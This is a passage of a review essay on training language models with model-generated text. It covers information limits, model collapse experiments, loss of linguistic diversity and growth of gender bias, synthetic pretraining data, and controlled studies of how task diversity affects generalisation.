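Selection changes proportions, but it's a separate question whether copies can teach a model anything that their sources could not. Information theory sets a limit. Let W be some fact about the world, S a source, P a paraphrase of it and Q what the paraphraser already knows. If the fact influences the paraphrase only through S and Q, then:

I(W; P) ≤ I(W; S, Q)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A paraphrase therefore contains no more information about the world than its source and the paraphraser's knowledge combined.

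A witness who reports the result of a coin toss correctly 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits of the one bit needed to know the result. A thousand articles based only on that report still provide at most 0.53 bits. Two more witnesses, equally reliable and making independent errors, would add information, since the majority of three is right 97 per cent of the time. A very large corpus of commentary can therefore rest on a small number of observations. The limit is looser when the paraphraser is an expert, or a language model that has read many other documents, because the paraphraser's other knowledge may then contribute a great deal.

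Mutual information, however, doesn't account for the computation needed to work something out. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, but a reader who sees "83 × 97" doesn't have to search for them. The axioms of geometry imply all its theorems, yet a student learns more from a textbook than from a list of axioms. A network has limited size and training time, so a rewrite that spells out the missing steps may teach it something it could not have extracted from the original. The information limit therefore rules out learning the result of an experiment that nobody has run or described, but it allows new deductions and new combinations of known ideas, which are much of what people mean by novel reasoning.

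### Outside checks

A second way around the limit is to add information from outside the text. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1 per cent of the time. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution. If a proof checker picks out the correct solutions, the next model can train on those alone.

This is the same selection process that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, with correctness in place of popularity. Their theorem also implies that repeated selection converges on the best outputs the initial model could already produce, and that an output with zero probability stays at zero. A checker can make a rare method of proof common, but only if the model still gives that method some probability. However, the theorem assumes that each model reproduces its training distribution perfectly. A real network may generalise from verified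 solutions and attempt things that were previously out of its reach.

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, shows how much a system can learn from its own output. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. A neural network proposed moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead to find better moves. The system played against itself, and training adjusted the network to match both the search's choices and the final results. The improved network then guided the next round of games. AlphaZero beat leading chess programs, and grandmasters studied its games for unfamiliar ideas, such as giving up pieces for long-term activity. All of its training games were its own output, but the rules determined the result of each one, and the search worked out consequences of those rules.

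Researchers now use similar checks with language models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), counts a process as self-improvement even if it relies on external verifiers, provided it runs without continuous human supervision. Guo and colleagues offer some evidence that it matters what the check selects for. When they repeatedly trained models on generated text, the systematic relationship between sentence structure and meaning lasted only when a filter kept passages that did well on comprehension tasks. Keeping the same share at random did not preserve it. Another language model judged the passages, which is a weaker kind of check than a proof checker or the rules of chess.

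Values have no objective test of success like checkmate in chess. A developer can ask people or another model to judge whether an answer is kind or fair, but those judgements reflect the judges' own preferences, and repeated selection spreads those preferences. How self-generated data can improve a model is therefore better understood for mathematics and games than for ethics.

### How well the assumptions fit real training

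Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position* examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups: rising error on real data, distortion of the original distribution, and smaller gains from additional data. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, so they took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

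*Position* also argues that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that new data replaces old data. Developers don't discard existing web data after training a model, and training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for its third. Assuming that data accumulates is more realistic, though imperfect. Experiments suggest that average error stabilises if developers train on a sample of the accumulated data instead of all of it, but *Position* found no proof of this.

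Real training also differs from the theory in other ways that could help or hurt. The web's AI text comes from many models, and people edit some of it, so a fact that one model drops may survive in another's output, unless the models share the same gaps. Developers' quality filters can remove bad output, but filtering is also a form of selection, and repeated use could favour whatever style the filter scores highly. Developers have trained only a few generations of models since chatbots became common, so effects that begin in the first few rounds, such as tail loss and selection, matter more for now than results about the distant future.

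*Position* concludes that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely but that some of the tail will be lost, and it cannot determine how much or how quickly. The proofs about accumulation don't settle this because they concern average error. Suppose an idea makes up 1/1000 of an original corpus, and nine successive models each add as much text as the original corpus contained, without ever mentioning the idea. The idea is still in the corpus, but its share has fallen to 1/10,000. Experiments would have to show whether a model trained on that corpus would ever raise the idea unprompted.

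## Experiments that train on model-written text

To test these predictions, some researchers build the chains of models that the theory describes, which show how effects build up over generations. Others train a single model on a corpus with a chosen share of synthetic text, which is closer to how developers use synthetic data.

### Chains of models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used the fine-tuned model to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on it, and repeated this for up to nine generations. Errors accumulated, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured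 tails. When the team kept a random tenth of the original articles in the training data, the models got only slightly worse.

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, ran a similar chain for ten generations, using the same dataset and GPT-2, an OpenAI model of about the same size. The table shows perplexity and entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of the validation loss and expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely words. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words.

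| Generation | Perplexity, own output only | Entropy, own output only | Perplexity, 10% real text | Entropy, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 2.64 | 32.9 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 1.25 | 33.8 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 102.5 | 0.94 | 33.3 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 208.0 | 0.78 | 29.7 | 2.21 |

Without real text, perplexity improved for two generations before it rose steeply, but entropy fell from the start. A developer who watched only the validation loss would have missed the early fall in entropy. With 10 per cent real text, perplexity after ten generations was slightly better than at the start, but entropy was still more than a third lower. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy should have an entropy close to its loss. The original model did (entropy 3.48, loss 3.43), but the last one did not (entropy 2.21, loss 3.39), which suggests it had become overconfident.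 The comparison is rough, because Zhang measured entropy and loss on different texts.

Zhang also tried to repair models from different points in a chain trained on children's stories. After a brief treatment with 0.5 per cent real text, a model from generation 2 had a perplexity of 64 and one from generation 8 had 124. A longer treatment with 10 per cent real text brought every model's perplexity to between 37 and 41. The experiment used only one chain, but it suggests that average error can come back down if enough of the original text is still available.

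Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from keeping old data, as their theory predicts. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. Replacement raised the loss on unseen stories in every setup, and raised it faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. The team also tested an intermediate case from their theory, in which the latest model writes a full replacement dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The loss still rose, but more slowly than when the replacement dataset stayed the same size.

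However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The result therefore shows that keeping the first dataset helps, whoever wrote it, not that human writing has a special protective effect.

### Which parts of language disappear first

When each model in a chain trains on the previous one's output, the text can lose variety in ways that average loss doesn't show. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), Guo, Shang and colleagues measured the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings in the output of successive models. All three declined, especially in tasks that call for creativity.

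Guo and colleagues, whose work on cultural evolution the previous section introduced, followed the losses in more detail. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so changes could pass between generations only through the text. They repeated each condition five times.

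The team ranked 50 types of sentence construction by frequency. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, while the most common quarter had kept 88 per cent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted nearly nine. Irregular verb forms in English fell by 43 per cent. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

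The study also tested an ability related to novel reasoning, using COGS, a benchmark of compositional generalisation that checks whether a model can interpret familiar words and structures in unfamiliar combinations. Accuracy rose from 34 to 39 per cent over three generations, then fell to 21 per cent by the tenth. With the comprehension filter from the previous section, which kept the best 70 per cent of passages, accuracy was still 41 per cent at the end, though irregular verb forms still fell by 15 per cent. The filter also brought in outside knowledge, because the 13-billion-parameter model that judged the passages was larger than the models that wrote them.

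Guo and colleagues interpret the early rise as a sign that repeated learning first makes language more systematic and then, without pressure to communicate, makes it lose content. To test whether the first generations had merely cleaned up messy text, they repeated the experiment with artificially regular sentences. Their measure of how closely sentence structure follows meaning still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, so this control supports the late decline much better than the early gain. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of simplified neural networks can settle on structured data instead of declining, although those networks lack the nonlinear steps that language models depend on.

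### Code models that review their own programs

Programs are easier to check than essays, so code is a natural place to look for a chain that improves itself. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, they selected 5,000 generated programs and fine-tuned the model on them for 3,000 steps. Some chains used every program, some used fixed checks (the program had to compile, or be long enough and not too repetitive), and others kept the quarter that the model itself rated highest.

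The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved problems in HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. For each model, it gives the fixed check and the form of self-review that did best on this benchmark.

| Model | Before | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
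| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every chain ended well below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs an outside check, because a model's own ratings drift along with its output. They prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, its review has no effect. But self-review produced the best final score for three of the four models. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, two models did best with no review.

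The fixed checks may have been too weak. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of selected programs that ran from 33 to 90 per cent in the last round, but a program can run and still solve the wrong problem. Testing whether each program gave correct answers would be closer to the proof checkers and game rules that make self-improvement possible in theory. It's also unclear how much of the damage came from narrow fine-tuning in general, because none of the five main conditions trained a model on human-written code for the same number of steps.

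### Bias in generated biographies

Most of these experiments measure ability or variety, but *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) examined something closer to values. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds. In some chains it completed the first 30 tokens of human biographies, and in others it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. Training either continued with the same model each round or restarted from an earlier one, in which case only the text carried over.

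To measure bias, the team showed the model human biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences:

gap = √(average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

If a model recognised 90 per cent of male surgeons and 70 per cent of female surgeons, the difference for that profession would be 20 points. Squaring the differences gives large ones more weight and stops a bias towards men in one profession from cancelling a bias towards women in another. After the first training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 points. The table shows how the gap changed after that, along with final scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25 per cent.

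| Training text | Same model continues? | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, repeated | Yes | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Completed openings | Yes | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Written after examples | Yes | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Completed openings | No | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Written after examples | No | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

Bias grew in all four synthetic conditions and stayed higher in three of them. In the fourth, where a single model kept training on biographies written after examples, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model was scoring at chance on MMLU and had become worse at recognising professions, so the smaller gap probably didn't mean the model was fairer. The control condition, which repeated human biographies, showed that repetition alone didn't increase the gap.

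In three of the four conditions, the gap grew by 3 to 4.5 points after one round, while the MMLU score barely changed or fell slightly. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias can grow before general ability declines much. They also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the models otherwise seemed healthy, but they measured it on each round's training data, so the drop may only mean that the generated biographies were easier to predict.

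In the chain with completed openings and a continuing model, the advantage for female nurses grew from 9 to 43 points and the advantage for male attorneys from 21 to 49, while the gap for rappers shrank from 15 to 5. A separate benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a near-identical alternative. That share started at 57.8 per cent and ended lower in two conditions and higher in the other two. The tables give one result per condition without error bars, so small differences may be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that one kind of gender association can strengthen when models train on generated text, but the effect on social bias in general is less clear.

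### One generation at scale

These chains lack the new human writing and the output of many different models that real training data contain. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little is known about how models affect one another over time when they learn from each other's output. Single-generation experiments leave out long-term feedback, but they can use realistic mixtures and much more data.

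In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrased some of these pages in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. The team trained models on each kind of text alone and in mixtures, then measured their loss on Wikipedia and 14 other kinds of English text.

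| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less data, at larger budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

A speed-up of five to ten times corresponds to a smaller difference in loss than it may seem. Kang and colleagues describe the loss of a model trained on D tokens as:

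loss = B/D^β + E

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β describe how quickly the rest falls. If β were 0.3, halving the rest would take ten times as much data, so a training mixture that halved it would count as a tenfold speed-up.

The best share of rephrased text settled near 30 per cent. For Wikipedia-style text it was about the same at every scale, and for questions and answers it fell to that level from about 50 per cent as models and datasets grew. The 30 per cent figure is approximate because the detailed search tested 20 and 50 per cent but nothing in between, though a 33 per cent mixture worked well in the main experiments. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 per cent in small experiments and rose with scale.

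Kang and colleagues found that a larger model didn't necessarily write better training text. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters produced more useful rephrasings than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. They tested this with only one size of student model, trained on 5 billion tokens.

These results suggest that synthetic text doesn't always harm a model. But they don't refute the theorems about collapse, because those theorems assume that the real training data come from the same distribution as the test data. Unfiltered web pages contain menus, advertisements and broken sentences, while much of the test text was cleaner. Some of the benefit of rephrasing may therefore come from cleaning the text, and the speed-up might be smaller against a well-filtered web corpus.

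### Why rephrasing and free generation differ

Rephrased text takes its content from source pages, so it can vary as much as those pages do, even if the model rewrites them all in the same style. But a model that writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords has to supply almost all of the content itself, and it will tend to repeat the facts and examples to which it assigns the highest probability.

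A rough calculation shows how limited that supply is. *It's All Training* (2026) cites estimates that language models can memorise about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a generator with 7 billion parameters could store about 1.8 to 3.2 gigabytes of information. A textbook corpus of 100 billion tokens would take up about 400 gigabytes at four characters per token. Even allowing for the redundancy of ordinary prose, most of such a corpus would have to restate or recombine information the generator had already stored. Rephrasing avoids this limit because each source page adds information from outside the generator.

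This explanation fits the results, but Kang and colleagues didn't test it directly. They could have kept the textbook style and varied how much source material the generator was given. Style may also matter, because their test included many kinds of writing, and a model trained only on textbooks would predict most of them poorly even if it had learned the facts.

Style and the choice of test also help explain why textbook data has worked better elsewhere. Microsoft's Phi models made the method popular. Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained mainly on synthetic textbooks, matched the benchmark scores of much larger models. Microsoft brought back selected web text for later Phi models. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argue that synthetic text especially helps reasoning when the training budget is large, but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's factual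 grounding and make it more likely to invent facts. A textbook that works through a problem step by step may teach reasoning efficiently without covering the range of what people write about.

In *It's All Training*, researchers from the company PleIAs and several universities tried to keep that benefit without relying on the generator's memory. They started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and their models turned each passage into about a hundred questions with reasoning and answers, varying the question type, difficulty, style and imagined user. The resulting corpus, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens and also includes arithmetic, creative writing and editing tasks.

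The team then trained three identical models with 600 million parameters, one each on SYNTH, Wikipedia and educational PDF documents. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. It had practised answering questions throughout its training. Before the comparison, the other two received extra training in following instructions and answering multiple-choice questions, but this was only about 0.2 per cent of their total training. The SYNTH model's advantage may therefore reflect a better match between training and testing as well as better content. It did worse than comparable published models on tests of broad web knowledge, as expected from a corpus with so few sources.

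SYNTH also shows how the design of synthetic data can shape a model's dispositions. One fifth of its questions are impossible, ambiguous or based on a mistake, and their answers are refusals, corrections or expressions of doubt. The researchers included these questions because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always give one. They credit this choice with part of their models' factual precision. Later fine-tuning experiments show that model output can also pass on traits that nobody intended.

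### Accuracy and originality

Few of these experiments directly test whether a model can produce something new. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on it. Benchmark accuracy comes closer to measuring reasoning, but it can hide a loss of variety. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while another always solves the same 12 and never the rest. The second has the higher average score, 12 per cent against 10. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the first will almost certainly solve all of them at least once, while the second will still solve only 12.

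When a reliable checker is available, the first model is far more useful for finding new results. The experiments on code models came close to measuring this difference. Song and colleagues generated 200 attempts at every problem, but their main results used these to estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. Counting the problems each model solved at least once in the same 200 attempts would show whether training a model on its own programs had also narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

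## Controlled tests of how varied data must be for generalisation

Nobody can reliably check whether an answer is new to a model trained on trillions of words. Some researchers therefore train small models on artificial tasks. They write the program that generates the data, so they know which problems a model has seen and can test it on others. They can also change how varied the data are while keeping the amount fixed, which is hard to do with web text.

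### Remembered tasks and general rules

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests how many tasks a model must be trained on before it can solve new ones. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, but they are trained on numbers instead of words. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The model must predict the output for the next set of inputs. Its parameters don't change, so it must infer the task from the prompt, an ability called in-context learning.

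The team drew M lists of weights at random, each defining one task, and used only those in training. Every training sequence had new inputs and noise, so only the tasks repeated. The team then tested the model on newly drawn weights and compared its predictions with those of two ideal predictors.

One of these, which the paper calls dMMSE, works like a lookup. It is the best possible predictor if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It averages their weights, and tasks that fit the examples better have more influence:

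influence of a task ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor, ridge regression, allows any weights at all. It fits the examples directly, with a slight pull towards zero:

weights = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

The difference is easiest to see with a single weight, the slope of a line. Suppose that training included only slopes of 1 and 2, and that the new task has a slope of 1.4. Half the examples are at x = 1 and half at x = 2, and all of them happen to lie exactly on the line. With σ² = 0.25, as in the experiment, the two predictors estimate the slope as follows:

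| Examples in the prompt | Lookup | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

More examples bring ridge regression closer to 1.4. They take the lookup further away, because 1 is the nearest slope on its list.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the lookup, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To find the threshold between the two behaviours, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences from the same tasks. Below roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks (2^14 to 2^15), this extra training made the model more like the lookup and worse on new tasks. Above that range, the model became more like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

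The lookup has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so when the model generalised above the threshold, its training loss was slightly higher than the lookup's. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, but when the team raised that number from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, so the model had not generalised just by seeing enough tasks to cover all the possibilities.

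### Generalisation that fades

The threshold also depends on the network's size. A smaller transformer needed only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the number. A larger network can store more tasks, which may be why it needs more variety before it generalises. However, widening the main model made no difference.

Training time also affects generalisation. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, which are sequences where the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. Networks trained on few chains memorised them, while those trained on many learned to estimate the probabilities from the current sequence, which also works for unfamiliar chains. Networks trained on an intermediate number learned the general method but later lost it as they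 memorised the training chains.

This temporary phase lasted longer as the number of chains K approached an upper threshold K₂:

duration ∝ 1/(K₂ − K)²

Halving the distance to the threshold makes the phase last four times as long. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above K₂ the network can no longer store the chains reliably, so it keeps using the general method. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for documents generated from a set of topics. A model that generalises early in training may therefore stop generalising later. However, Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when they trained their small transformers four times longer.

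### Many tasks of few kinds

Training data can contain an enormous number of tasks but very few kinds of task. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on about a billion sequences, each generated from a newly drawn mathematical function. The functions came from only one or two families, such as straight lines and sine waves. A model trained on two families could identify the right one from a few examples and then make good predictions.

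The researchers then gave the model examples from the sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated, but when both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and didn't follow the examples. Predictions also deteriorated sharply for waves with frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, which appeared in only about 100 of the billion training examples.

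The training data never included a sum of functions from different families, so the model had no examples of how to combine them, even though such a sum seems only slightly new because its parts are familiar. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on a general ability built into transformers.

Later work suggests that varied tasks can sometimes help a model generalise beyond that coverage. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses tasks that lie in low-dimensional subspaces, such as lines or planes within a larger space. It proves that diverse training tasks can allow a model to generalise to regions that had zero probability under the training distribution, and finds similar behaviour in transformers such as GPT-2. Together, these results suggest that generalisation depends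 on how the training tasks relate to the new one, as well as how many there are.

### The same facts in different contexts

To use a fact in a new context, a model has to separate it from the sentence in which it appeared. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built an artificial version of this problem. Each fact is a pair of symbols, like a country and its capital. Each template stands in for a kind of sentence and has a statistical pattern of filler symbols with two places for the fact. They used 100 facts and 10 templates, and varied the number of templates in which each fact appeared during training from one to nine. Each fact and each template appeared about equally often in every version, so the experiment changed the variety of the data but not the quantity.

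In the test, each model saw the first half of a sequence, including the first symbol of a fact, and had to complete the rest. All the models eventually did this perfectly for fact-template combinations from their training data. On new combinations, their performance depended on how the templates differed.

| What differs between templates | Effect when each fact appeared in only one or two |
|---|---|
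| Position of the fact | Severe failure to recall facts |
| Pattern of filler symbols | Fact recall slightly slower, but filler predictions get worse with long training |
| Both | Failure on facts and filler |

When the fact was always in the same place, the model could use its position to find it, so it needed little variety in its training data. Without that cue, the model could recall a fact perfectly in one context and fail to recall it in another.

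More varied data also took longer to learn. After about 3,000 training steps, models trained on an intermediate number of templates per fact recalled facts best, because those trained on the most templates were still learning. The latter had caught up by 16,000 steps. Models trained on the fewest templates did not improve significantly with more training, except when the fact was always in the same place.

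Behnia and colleagues also tested which part of the network was responsible. A transformer first turns its input into internal features, and an output layer then turns those features into probabilities for the next symbol. The team took a model trained on narrow data, with each fact in one template, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer on data with nine templates per fact. Performance on new combinations barely improved. When they froze the features from a model trained on varied data, a new output layer worked perfectly even when trained only on the narrow data. But if the rest of the network also trained on the narrow data, the features deteriorated.

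Low variety in the training data had therefore damaged the network's features as well as its final step. The network was large enough to generalise, and a general solution would have fitted the narrow data equally well, but training didn't find it. However, only one layer was retrained, and post-training usually changes far more of a language model, so this result doesn't show that the damage would be permanent in a language model.

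The experiment suggests that two kinds of derivative data, exact copies and paraphrases, can have different effects, because only a paraphrase can put a fact in a new template. A corpus with few original observations might therefore still teach its facts well if the rewriting varies enough. A thousand articles that all follow the structure of one press release would help much less.

### Measuring originality

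The tests described so far have a right answer or a best prediction. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* uses four small tasks with many right answers to measure how often a model produces a new one. In the simplest, the training examples come from a hidden family tree, and each lists two siblings followed by their parent. The model has to produce new examples that fit the tree. Putting the parent last imitates the pun about spies and sneakers, where the word that links the other two comes last. In the other three tasks, the model has to produce triangles from a network of connections, or jumbled lists of connections that can be rearranged into a circle or a line.

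The score counts only outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another:

score = distinct, valid, new outputs / all outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 examples, of which 900 are valid. If 600 of the valid examples are copies from the training data and the other 300 include only 200 distinct examples, the score is 0.20, whereas a test of validity alone would give 0.90.

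The easiest way to make a new example is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. Ordinary next-token training does little to teach a model this method, because both children appear in the text before the parent, so the model only needs to find the parent they share. It therefore has to learn separately which sibling can follow which. For 100 parents with 50 children each, learning the links between parents and children takes on the order of 5,000 examples (100 × 50), while learning the pairs of siblings takes on the order of 250,000 (100 × 50²).

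The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to predict several tokens at once without seeing the correct earlier ones. This training raised Gemma's score nearly fivefold on the family-tree and triangle tasks and greatly reduced how much training data it copied. A diffusion model, which starts with a blank sequence and fills it in over several passes, scored up to five times higher than a transformer of similar size trained to predict the next token. But small transformers gained little or nothing from predicting several tokens at once.

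Adding a random, meaningless string to the start of each training example also helped. Given a new string, the model produced varied and often original outputs even when it always chose the most likely next token. The researchers don't yet know why this works.

All of these methods used the same training examples, so a model's originality depends on how it learns and samples as well as on its training data. According to the paper, the difference between next-token and multi-token training should shrink as the dataset grows. The paper's tasks capture only a limited kind of novelty, since every new output follows the same rules as the training examples. On some tasks, every method still scored low.

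### Varied reasoning data in a language model

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested variety at a scale much closer to that of a commercial model. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the training mixture consisted of questions with worked answers, taken from a large, varied dataset for one model, a small, carefully selected dataset for another, and both combined for the third. They later fine-tuned all four models on the small dataset. The table shows average scores before and after fine-tuning, with harder tests used after.

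| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, selected | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues report that, after pretraining, the model with the large, varied dataset scored 9.09 points higher than the one with the small dataset. They credit scale and diversity, but their experiment can't separate the two. The large dataset had 336 billion tokens. The small one had 1.2 million examples with answers averaging over 10,000 tokens, or at least 12 billion tokens in all. A fifth of the training mixture is 200 billion tokens, so the small dataset would have to be repeated up to about 17 times to fill it, while the large one would not need repeating. The large dataset also had much shorter answers (about 550 tokens on average) and covered more science and general reasoning.

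Most of the difference came from mathematics, where the large dataset led by 23 points, compared with 7 in science, 6 in code and less than 1 in general reasoning. The test problems had known answers and resembled the question-and-answer format of the training data. The gain is therefore evidence that the model became better at applying known methods, but little evidence about whether it could invent new ones.

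The advantage lasted. With twice as much fine-tuning, the model pretrained without reasoning data improved only to 34.0, still below all the others. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 37.9, while the model pretrained on both datasets averaged 56.7. The more varied data did worse in fine-tuning, though. The three models that had already seen reasoning data averaged 45.0 when fine-tuned on the small dataset and only 31.5 when fine-tuned on the large, varied one.

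*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) varies diversity more directly. Researchers had a model write new mathematics problems based on a chosen number of existing ones. With one seed problem, every new problem was a variation on it, while using all the existing problems produced a set about as diverse as the original. They then fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on such data and found that measured diversity correlated with performance. This comes close to testing derivativeness directly, because it changes how many original problems the training data is based on. However, it concerns fine-tuning on school mathematics, and other differences between the datasets could explain the correlation.

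*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from a larger model, a partly trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers continued pretraining it on different selections of its original data, some chosen because they had encouraged pattern-matching earlier in training and others because they had encouraged generalisation. Each selection pushed the model towards the intended behaviour, while on randomly chosen data it switched back and forth between the two. The researchers used a single test both to choose the data and to measure the results, so it is unclear how widely the effect applies.

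### From artificial tasks to web text

These experiments support a limited claim about the concepts a model can represent: a network large enough to learn a general rule, and trained on plenty of data that follow it, may still learn a list of cases if the data are too uniform. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives an example with abstract rules in which tokens play different roles. When particular tokens always had the same role in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed after the researchers reversed the roles, but models with a larger vocabulary succeeded. The small-vocabulary models had apparently learned which token goes where instead of the rule.

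A corpus full of copies and commentary could have a similar effect if it showed each idea in only a few settings. But the researchers chose all of these rules in advance and put examples of them in the training data, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model could form a concept that its corpus never illustrates. The experiments also didn't measure values.

Some features of the thresholds seem robust. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the shift from memorising to generalising also occurs when the training tasks have more structure, regardless of which tasks are used for testing. The numbers apply much less widely. A threshold of about 30,000 applies to one network learning lists of eight weights, and it changes with the size of the network and the complexity of the task. Language models are thousands of times larger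 than these transformers, and their corpora contain far more kinds of task.

It is also unclear what would count as a task in web text. Two bread recipes might be one task or two, and a model may also learn arithmetic, chemistry and the imperative from a recipe. In the regression experiment, every task was equally common and unrelated to the others, whereas on the web a few kinds of text are very common, most are rare, and many overlap. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make their experiment more like language by turning its numbers into tokens, but couldn't get the model to learn well.

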